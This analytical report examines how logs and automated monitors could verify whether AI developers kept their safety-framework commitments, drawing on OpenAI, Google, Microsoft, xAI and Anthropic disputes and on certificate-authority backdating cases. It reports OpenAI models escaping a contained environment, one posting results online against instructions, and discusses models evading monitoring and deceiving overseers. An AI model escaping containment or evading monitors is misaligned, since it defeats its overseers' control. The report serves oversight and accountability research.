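If OpenAI had logged its risk finding, a program could easily have established from that entry alone that GPT-5.3-Codex counted as High. OpenAI had set thresholds on three cyber tests, and GPT-5.3-Codex was its first model to pass them all. The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short on consistency. On a benchmark of flaws in web applications, the new model scored 90%, against 87% for the old one. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was High, but treated it as High because it couldn't rule it out.

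On the Midas Project's reading, the breach is then

```
large_internal_deploy(c) AND ONCE high_cyber(c)
          AND NOT ONCE misalignment_safeguards(c)
```

On OpenAI's reading, the formula needs one more condition:

```
large_internal_deploy(c) AND ONCE high_cyber(c)
          AND autonomous(c)
          AND NOT ONCE misalignment_safeguards(c)
```

If a complete log shows a large internal deployment after the High finding but no misalignment safeguards, the first formula returns a breach, while the second leaves the residual `autonomous(c)`, which requires judgment. The log can't show which formula is correct.

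It would also be hard to settle whether the model had long-range autonomy. According to Nolan, OpenAI acknowledges that it has no definitive way to measure it. The company relied on proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked this autonomy, since an earlier and less advanced model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

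OpenAI seems to have used a different burden of proof for each condition. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that out, but as lacking autonomy because tests hadn't demonstrated it. If it had been equally cautious about both, it might have had to apply the safeguards even under its own reading of the framework.

The two abilities also overlap. Under OpenAI's definitions, a model can be High in cybersecurity if it automates attacks from start to finish, and it has long-range autonomy if it can carry out a long sequence of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. A model that is High for automating whole attacks probably has much of that autonomy too. But a model can also be High for automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities, which may take less autonomy.

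The Midas Project's reading also requires some judgment. A monitor would have to know what "large-scale" means. If OpenAI had logged some safeguards, a reviewer would have to decide whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk from a misaligned model, as the High standard requires. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls this standard "super vague". The reviewer could avoid that question only if there were no safeguards at all.

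The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. The log would help a little here, by showing that the April 2025 text was still in force and that the clarification appeared in a system card on launch day. A monitor should therefore check the release against the April 2025 text and treat the clarification as OpenAI's interpretation of it.

The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

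### The same safeguards after an incident

In July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a contained test environment and reached the internet. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that some experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment.

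The dispute in February was about whether the framework required the safeguards, while the one in July was about whether they were in place and worked. An "incident discovered" entry is relevant evidence, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI never installed a safeguard, installed it badly, or installed one that met the High standard and still failed. The first possibility can be checked from log entries if OpenAI logs its safeguards, but the other two require an investigation.

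The rule also may not have covered what the models were doing. OpenAI's November definition of internal deployment refers to practical work by employees, so testing a model in a contained environment may not count, even on a large scale.

### The missing risk tiers

A second complaint from the Midas Project concerned OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September the group accused the company of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. OpenAI had made three major releases since May: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The system cards for these models assigned no risk tiers and had no sections matching the framework's four risk categories.

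Anyone can check this absence, because the system cards are public. A program could search each card for a tier in each category and return a list of the missing ones. The harder question is whether OpenAI had promised to publish the tiers, or even to assign them every time. Three passages in OpenAI's framework bear on this:

- When it analyses risks, the company estimates them with tiers "where appropriate and practicable".
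- When it decides whether to accept the remaining risk, it reviews the tiers for each category. This sentence has no such qualification.
- It documents the results of its assessments in a Model Report and publishes "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reports at launch.

The passage on accepting risk is the strongest basis for the complaint, since nobody can review a tier that hasn't been assigned. But it describes an internal step. In the passage on publication, OpenAI promises details without specifying that they include tiers. OpenAI could therefore have assigned tiers to all three models, recorded them in its Model Reports and left them out of the system cards.

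Under the framework, the Model Report serves as the public transparency report that California's SB 53 requires. If a Model Report with tiers exists, critics can reasonably ask where the published version is. OpenAI might answer that the law requires only summaries of its risk assessments.

With internal entries, a monitor could at least find out whether OpenAI had assigned the tiers before release:

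```
deploy(c) AND NOT (
          (ONCE EXISTS x. tier(c,"cyber",x)) AND
          (ONCE EXISTS x. tier(c,"CBRN",x)) AND
          (ONCE EXISTS x. tier(c,"loss of control",x)))
```

Here `x` is the tier number, and CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The formula leaves out harmful manipulation, which has no tiers. For each of the other three categories, the log would need a risk finding with the checkpoint, tier and date.

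OpenAI told Forlini that it was confident in its compliance with SB 53. It repeated that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices align with legal requirements.

This reply is stronger for some categories than for others. OpenAI assessed the new models under the Preparedness Framework and classified Astra as Critical for cyberattacks. That framework defines Critical for cyberattacks in almost the same words that the newer framework uses to define Tier 3 for cyber offence. The definitions of High and Critical for biological and chemical weapons likewise match Tiers 2 and 3 for CBRN. A monitor could use a conversion table, as Arfelt and colleagues did for the grant foundation's log, and count "Critical" as "Tier 3". Readers could then work out the tier even though the system card doesn't state it.

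No such conversion is available for loss of control. The Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework does not assess this risk. Its nearest category, AI self-improvement, measures how much a model speeds up research. The tiers for loss of control also depend on whether a model can evade monitoring and deceive its overseers, so a model could score high on one scale and low on the other.

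OpenAI did publish some relevant test results in its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, which reports that Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as circumventing controls. This could count as publishing details of an assessment, but it compares the two models' tendency to misbehave, whereas the tiers describe what a model can do. A model that rarely evades its monitors could still belong in a high tier if it can evade them reliably when it tries.

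So the complaint is weakest for cyberattacks and strongest for loss of control. Even there, OpenAI could claim that it wasn't yet "appropriate and practicable" to use those tiers, most of which the framework describes as exploratory. A log could show whether OpenAI reached that conclusion before the release or offered it only after the complaint. A news search found no later public step by the state, OpenAI or the Midas Project.

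Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini that under SB 53 it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". A developer that must follow its own framework has a reason to include phrases like "where appropriate and practicable". One of the early choices California faces in implementing the law is how detailed frameworks should be, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026). If the state accepts very general frameworks, future complaints will probably depend on wording, as this one does.

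### A late model card, an unapproved test and a missed date

Three older cases involve simpler rules about time. None was a breach of a safety framework then in force, but the rules resemble promises that a framework could contain.

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025 and published the model card, a document on the model's testing and limits, about three weeks later. In 2023 Google had joined other companies in promising the White House that they would publish reports on significant new models. Google's explanation was that the March version was an experimental release. The test would be

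```
deploy(c) IMPLIES ONCE model_card(c)
```

Both dates are public, so the program can be run without a log. It will find a breach if the experimental release counts as deployment, but not if only general availability does. SB 53's definition of deployment would have weakened Google's argument, but Google could still have claimed that the experimental release was mainly for evaluation. Critics also complained that the card contained little about safety, which the program couldn't detect from the dates.

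The Microsoft case most closely matches the approval rule used in the earlier examples. The New York Times reported in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India in 2022, before a safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI had approved the test. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed that it had used an early version.

The formula `deploy(c) AND NOT ONCE approve(c)` would have flagged the test, given log entries for the external deployment, the board's approvals and the checkpoint's hash. The hash would have left less room to dispute which model Microsoft had used. Microsoft would have logged the deployment, while OpenAI might have held the model's hash, so a monitor with only one company's log could have missed the breach or been unable to confirm it.

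Even with both logs, outsiders couldn't have known whether a small test needed the same approval as a full release, because the board's exact rules weren't public.

xAI's case leaves the least to argue about. In February 2025 the company published a draft of its safety framework and said that it would release a revised version within three months. The final framework appeared in August. The draft is the trigger, the final text is the response, and both are public. The Midas Project noticed the missed date in May, and xAI had let it pass without a public explanation. Whether a program starts counting from the first or the last day of February, August is too late.

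The finding is also narrow because it shows only that xAI was about three months late, not whether the final framework was good or how xAI managed risks in the meantime.

### How the cases divide

The table sorts the alleged breaches by what an outsider would need to judge whether a commitment was kept or broken. It leaves out the July dispute over OpenAI's safeguards because the public evidence doesn't identify a specific event to test.

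| What a verdict needs | Case | Deciding evidence or open question |
|---|---|---|
| Public dates | xAI's final framework | Dates of the draft and the final text |
| Internal entries | Anthropic's late evaluations | Completion dates of two sets of evaluations |
| Internal entries | Microsoft's test in India | Hash of the model, start of the test, date of the board's approval |
| Interpretation or judgment | Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card | Does an experimental release count? |
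| Interpretation or judgment | Anthropic's replaced autonomy tasks | Did the policy have to change first? |
| Interpretation or judgment | Anthropic's missing techniques | How much did the tests underestimate the models? |
| Interpretation or judgment | Anthropic's sixfold buffer | Were rough predictions good enough? |
| Interpretation or judgment | GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards | Did the rule also require long-range autonomy? |
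| Interpretation or judgment | OpenAI's missing risk tiers | Did the framework require tiers, and in public? |

Some of these placements are debatable. The two in the middle group are based on the rule's apparent meaning, and someone who thinks Anthropic only had to start its evaluations on time would move that case to the last group. Gemini 2.5 Pro would move to the first group if everyone accepted that opening a model to the public is a release.

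Even in the last group, a log could show whether OpenAI had assigned tiers internally and which techniques Anthropic had used in each test. The parties could then argue about the rule without having to guess at the facts.

The proportions in the table don't reliably show how common each kind of breach is, because the known cases are not a random sample. A missed date is the easiest breach to notice, since an outsider needs only a calendar and two public documents. A missing section in a system card is nearly as easy to find. Outsiders can't tell that an evaluation was badly designed unless the company discloses it or an insider talks.

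The two cases that needed internal log entries to check became public because Anthropic reported its own late evaluations and journalists uncovered the test in India. There may be many similar cases that nobody has disclosed.

The sample also depends on who looked for lapses and what information they had. Four of the nine lapses come from a single self-review by Anthropic, which makes the company look worse than a competitor that never published one. The Midas Project has examined OpenAI closely, and OpenAI publishes long system cards that critics can compare with its frameworks. Watchdogs have much less to check when a developer makes few precise promises and publishes little about its models.

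## How can a log pass every test although a rule was broken?

A monitor with access to a developer's whole log could still miss a breach. An append-only log makes later changes to an entry detectable, but the developer may have written a false or meaningless entry in the first place, or none at all. The developer may also test one model and release another, or change a rule it was about to break.

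### Events that nobody enters

The approval rule in the earlier examples applies only to deployments in the log. If the imaginary company had never logged the release of checkpoint B, MonPoly would have found no deployment to test and reported no breach.

Browsers can largely close this gap for certificates. Before an authority signs the final version of a certificate, it can submit the contents to a public log, which returns a signed timestamp for the authority to embed in the certificate. A browser can then refuse any certificate without a timestamp, so an authority gains little by hiding a certificate from the logs. Kumar and colleagues note that Chrome announced plans in 2017 to require logging.

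Outsiders cannot refuse an unlogged model in this way if only the developer's own staff use it. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes an unreleased OpenAI model that hacked its way onto the internet and posted its benchmark results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, although OpenAI had told it to keep them private. OpenAI appears to have disclosed this at least ten weeks later. If the company had never logged the incident, a program checking its incident deadlines would have found nothing wrong.

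A developer could set up its computers to run only checkpoints with a logged approval. This would prevent careless omissions, but the staff who control the system could switch this restriction off.

An outside check would have to measure something other than the log. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating a data centre's total computing from measurements such as its power use, then checking whether the declared uses add up to that total. An unexplained remainder could be an unlogged training run or deployment. But the method is meant for activities that occupy thousands of AI chips for several months, so a small internal trial could go unnoticed. Inspectors would also have to check that the company had no hidden data centres.

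Employees can report missing entries too. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well they work, because that depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal those people are.

### False dates

In 2016 Mozilla discovered that WoSign, a Chinese certificate authority, had put false dates on certificates to get round a deadline. WoSign denied this until Mozilla had enough data to prove it, according to Mozilla's *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016). Google (2016), which took part in the investigation, reported the conclusion that WoSign had broken the rules "knowingly and intentionally".

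The deadline concerned SHA-1, a hash algorithm that was no longer secure. From 1 January 2016, certificate authorities were not allowed to issue certificates that used it. Firefox and Chrome enforced the ban by reading each certificate's start date, but the authority chooses that date. A certificate signed in January 2016 but dated December 2015 would therefore pass the browsers' check, as well as a lint that used the start date to decide whether the ban applied.

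Mozilla's *WoSign and StartCom* explains why investigators became suspicious of 62 certificates dated Sunday, 20 December 2015. WoSign normally issued this type of certificate during office hours on working days, with a break for lunch, but the times on these 62 were spread over the whole 24 hours. It was more likely that someone had changed the date than that staff had worked all day and night on a Sunday.

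That evidence was circumstantial, but six of the certificates contained timestamps from public logs. Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues* lists one with a start date of 20 December and a log timestamp of 18 January. WoSign had to obtain the timestamp before signing the certificate, so it can't have signed it before 18 January. Three of the six timestamps were from January and the other three from 31 December, just before the ban. Most of the 898 WoSign certificates with embedded timestamps had a gap of less than three hours between the start date and the timestamp.

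StartCom, an authority that WoSign had bought without disclosing it, issued a certificate with the same date to Tyro, an Australian payments company. The certificate appeared in a public log on 8 June 2016, one day after Tyro's previous SHA-1 certificate had expired. WoSign first admitted that eight certificates were faulty and defended the rest. It later admitted to backdating 64 certificates, some deliberately and others because of bugs.

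An AI developer could backdate an approval in the same way. Suppose it releases a model on 20 March and afterwards logs an approval dated 19 March. A monitor could notice this if the developer had already logged the release, because the entry dated 19 March would come after the one dated 20 March. But if the developer logs the approval first and then the release, the entries are in date order and look normal.

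An independent timestamp would expose the false approval. If an outside service signs and dates the hash of each new entry, the signature proves that the entry existed by that time. An approval dated 19 March with a timestamp of 21 March would need an explanation. But the timestamp can't expose a deployment dated too late. If the company releases the model on 20 March, approves it on 24 March and logs the release as 25 March, all the timestamps will be consistent with the false date. The public release date can expose this when outsiders have access to the model, but there may be no such date for internal use.

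The timestamps must come from someone the company doesn't control. Kathleen posted draft terms for trusting the two authorities again, under which every new certificate would need timestamps from at least two logs, one belonging to Google and another belonging to neither Google nor the authority. For existing customers, Mozilla considered a weaker check that again relied on the start date. Firefox would reject certificates dated after 21 October, and Mozilla would permanently distrust the authorities if it discovered more backdating.

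### Entries that are true but empty

An "evaluation completed" entry can be correct even if the evaluation was too weak to find anything. Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim, even a true one, "fragile" if an independent party can't repeat the check under comparable conditions, or if the check produces a kind of evidence that can't support the claim.

Suppose a framework requires a developer to test each model for hidden objectives before release. The company asks the model a hundred questions, finds nothing suspicious and logs the test. A program that checks the log will return *kept*, although a model with a hidden objective could have given the same answers. The probes of internal activity mentioned earlier might do better if testers have the access to use them. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which such probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest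 ones.

An audit can also be completed without finding a broken rule. For more than three months in 2015, a flaw in the certificate authority WoSign's checks let people prove control of a domain through any port (a numbered channel on a computer). A researcher used the flaw to obtain a certificate for a university. The next audit didn't mention the problem, which WoSign said was "too technical" for most auditors to find, according to Mozilla. A log entry recording that audit would have been accurate but wouldn't have revealed the flaw.

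A framework can make empty entries less likely by requiring more detail, such as the name and version of the test, the methods used to draw out the model's abilities, the number of attempts and a hash of the full results. A program can check that the company has filled in these fields, but someone still has to read the results, and few people may be available to do it. Transformer reports that in California a single adviser reviews all the confidential summaries of risks from internal use.

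### Was the tested model the released one?

A log that records the checkpoint's hash at both evaluation and deployment can show that the company released the parameters it tested, but only if both entries are true.

Different hashes don't show how much two checkpoints differ. Saving the parameters with fewer decimal places changes the hash but may hardly affect the model's behaviour. A short round of extra training also changes the hash and might remove the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

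Some frameworks allow certain differences. In a footnote to its 2025 Preparedness Framework, quoted by Zhu, OpenAI says that models derived from one below a High threshold "ordinarily" need no additional safety measures. Developers can derive a model from another by fine-tuning the original (training it further), quantising it (storing its parameters less precisely) or distilling it (training another model to imitate it). To apply this rule, a program would need an entry linking each derived checkpoint to the original, and it still couldn't decide which cases are out of the ordinary.

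Conversely, one checkpoint can behave differently in two settings. A released model often has standing instructions, tools and filters that are separate from its parameters. If the company tests the model with a filter and releases it without one, the checkpoint hashes will match even though the test no longer represents the product. The log would reveal this only if it recorded a hash of the whole configuration.

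A mismatch between the hashes of the evaluated and released models can also be harmless. Transformer notes that evaluators often use "helpful-only" versions, which lack the released model's guardrails. If the company trained the guardrails into the released model, the two checkpoints have different hashes, and a strict formula will classify the released one as unevaluated. But testing the version without guardrails may have been the better way to find dangerous abilities.

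The log also can't show which file the company's computers ran, but an attested evaluation could. Secure hardware signs a statement recording which test program ran, the hash of the file it tested, and the result. The signature doesn't prove that the test was any good. Baker and colleagues say some of the necessary security features are already common in AI chips, but others pose unsolved technical problems.

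### When the rule changes first

In its first safety framework, Microsoft promised to discuss possible improvements to the framework every six months. In the version of February 2026, it promises to do so at least every twelve months. A nine-month gap between discussions breaks the first rule but not the second, so a program has to apply the version that was in force at the time. Microsoft mentioned an adjustment to the schedule in its changelog, but not that the interval had become longer.

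This example comes from *Silent Revision*, in which Zhu tracks 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions from seven developers. For each commitment in an older version, Zhu finds the matching passage in the newer one and codes the commitment as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed or moved elsewhere. Zhu also records new commitments. A change is material if it affects a commitment's scope, trigger, responsible party, strength, required disclosure or consequence.

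The next step was to see whether someone who read only the developer's account, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn about each material change. Developers had published accounts for eight of the twelve pairs, which contained 392 material changes:

| What the account identified | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The change and its direction | 140 | 36% |
| The commitment or its general type, but not the direction or substance | 134 | 34% |
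| Nothing about the change | 118 | 30% |

The last two rows together make up the 64% mentioned earlier for the strict standard, and the last row alone is the 30% for the lenient standard.

Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Excluding the few relocations doesn't change the percentage. Counting the 173 new commitments as changes too lowers the share to just under half.

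On the strict standard, developers failed to identify 70% of changes that weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. On the lenient standard, the figures were 33% and 30%. Developers therefore mentioned both kinds of change about equally often, but were less clear about the direction when a commitment became weaker. Zhu does not infer that they meant to hide anything.

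The way the rows were coded makes some of these numbers less certain. A Claude model did a first pass, then Zhu checked 244 of the 710 rows individually and accepted the other 466 after a spot check of 45. The coding was repeated with further Claude runs, and Zhu re-examined the 249 rows on which any run disagreed. These later checks lowered the strict rate only from 67% to 64%, but cut the lenient rate from 53% to 30%. Codes from two other Claude models agreed only weakly with the final codes on how clearly an account had announced a change. The percentages also depend on how finely a document is divided. Counting by section instead of by commitment gives a strict rate of 49% and a lenient rate of 20%.

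Several developers removed numbers that a program could have tested. In December 2025, xAI's criterion for deployment was that a model be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. The June 2026 version replaced this with general criteria for acceptable risk, and xAI published no account of the revision. Google DeepMind dropped "e.g. 2x" from a threshold for faster AI progress and said in its announcement that the revision had "sharpened" the definitions.

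Whether Anthropic broke its promise to define its next safety level in advance can depend on which version of its policy is applied. In its 2023 policy, the company sorted models and their safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and committed "to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the policy then in force did not publicly define ASL-4.

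Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the company had changed in October 2024 how the levels worked. It later added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", which were still missing.

They also disagreed about whether Anthropic had announced the change. The main version history didn't explicitly list it, but a marked-up copy of the policy linked from the same page showed it. Obsolete later added this to its article. A reader commented that the changelog had also included the change, and that Anthropic had replaced the promise with one to redefine its thresholds after reaching a new level.

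The policy in force in May 2025 no longer contained the promise, so a monitor applying that policy couldn't report a breach of it. Under the 2023 text, the case against Anthropic would have been stronger but not conclusive, because the company had introduced the ASL-3 protections as a precaution and hadn't determined that the model needed them.

Every test result must therefore name the version in force and identify it by the hash of its text. The result should also give the dates when that text applied. Zhu found material changes in only one of the nine silently replaced files, Meta's version 1.1. The replacement no longer covered models that merely match the most advanced ones, so testing the same model against the two copies of version 1.1 could produce different results.

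Naming the version prevents a monitor from applying the wrong rule, but it doesn't show that a rule became weaker. A monitor could also check the log against the previous version and report any verdict that differs. For clauses that a program can't test, Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens the clause.

### Evidence from outside the company

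Several of these remedies rely on records that the company doesn't control. An outside evaluator could provide one by signing a receipt that names the checkpoint's hash, the tests and the dates. A logged evaluation that never took place would have no receipt. METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report partly serves as such a receipt, but it refers to the "July 15th models", which is less exact than a hash.

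Separate organisations can also keep their own logs of the same events. After the flaw in its domain checks became known, WoSign listed 72 certificates issued through unusual ports. A participant in the public discussion said that his certificate was missing from the list. WoSign then acknowledged that its system hadn't directly recorded the port, so it couldn't guarantee that the list was complete. For an AI model, a cloud provider might have a record of when the model started running, and a customer might know when access began.

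Logs may conflict, as when only one of two logs contains an approval. David Basin and other researchers behind MonPoly have designed a rule language for incomplete and conflicting logs. Like the method of Garg and colleagues, it allows a condition to be unknown, so a monitor doesn't have to assume that either log is right.

| Remedy | What it can prove | What it leaves open | Use with AI developers |
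|---|---|---|---|
| Public release date | Outsiders had access by that day | Internal use and private previews | Outsiders have used it, for example in the Gemini 2.5 Pro case |
| Evaluator's receipt | An outsider tested a particular checkpoint on certain dates | Whether the tests were good enough | METR and others test models under voluntary agreements, and some reviews are public |
| Independent timestamp | An entry or text existed by a certain time | Whether it was true | The Internet Archive has dated copies of frameworks, but there is no known public log of safety decisions |
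| Comparison of separate logs | Two records agree or conflict | Which record is right, and events missing from both | Outsiders can't do this without access to the logs |
| Attested evaluation | A particular test ran on a particular file and gave a particular result | Whether the test was good enough | In 2025 Baker and colleagues still listed pilot programmes among the work to be done |

These remedies are stronger together. A receipt could show that an evaluator tested a checkpoint on 10 March, and an attestation from the company's servers could show that customers were using the same checkpoint on 20 March. Neither would show whether employees had been using it since February.

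### False alarms

A program can also report a breach when the company has kept its rule. Suppose a safety officer approves a model at a meeting on 9 March, the company releases it on 10 March, and an assistant logs the approval on 12 March. If the program uses the time of the entry, it will report a release without prior approval. If it uses the time of the meeting, the company passes, but so would a company that invented the meeting afterwards. The log should therefore record both times. When they lead to different verdicts, the program should return *undetermined* until someone finds other evidence, such as the minutes of the meeting.

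Investigators faced the same difficulty with WoSign. At the time, Chrome didn't require most of WoSign's certificates to be logged, so a certificate that appeared in a public log months after its start date might have been submitted late. Even a few certificates with embedded timestamps had unusually long gaps of up to 51 hours, which WoSign blamed on a connection fault.

A time-zone mistake can reverse the apparent order of two events. On the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, *TIME* republished an article about the model at about 9:45 Pacific time, but the page showed 6:45, which Obsolete suspected was a time-zone mistake. If the log showed an approval at 8:00, a monitor that used 6:45 as the release time would wrongly conclude that the release came first.

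Working days also differ between countries. Four WoSign certificates dated Sunday, 6 September 2015 looked as suspicious as the 62 from December until Mozilla took into account that that Sunday was a working day in China.

Other false alarms come from misclassifying events. Outside evaluators often need access to a model before the company approves its release. If the program counts that access as an external deployment, it will report a breach each time. The company could then avoid the alarm by not inviting evaluators. Each log entry for access should therefore state the purpose of the access.

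A similar confusion arose when WoSign issued a certificate for alicdn.com that the domain's owner had not requested. A program comparing the public logs with the owner's list would have correctly flagged it as unauthorised. But the owner confirmed that an attacker had been able to control content on the domain, and Mozilla did not blame WoSign.
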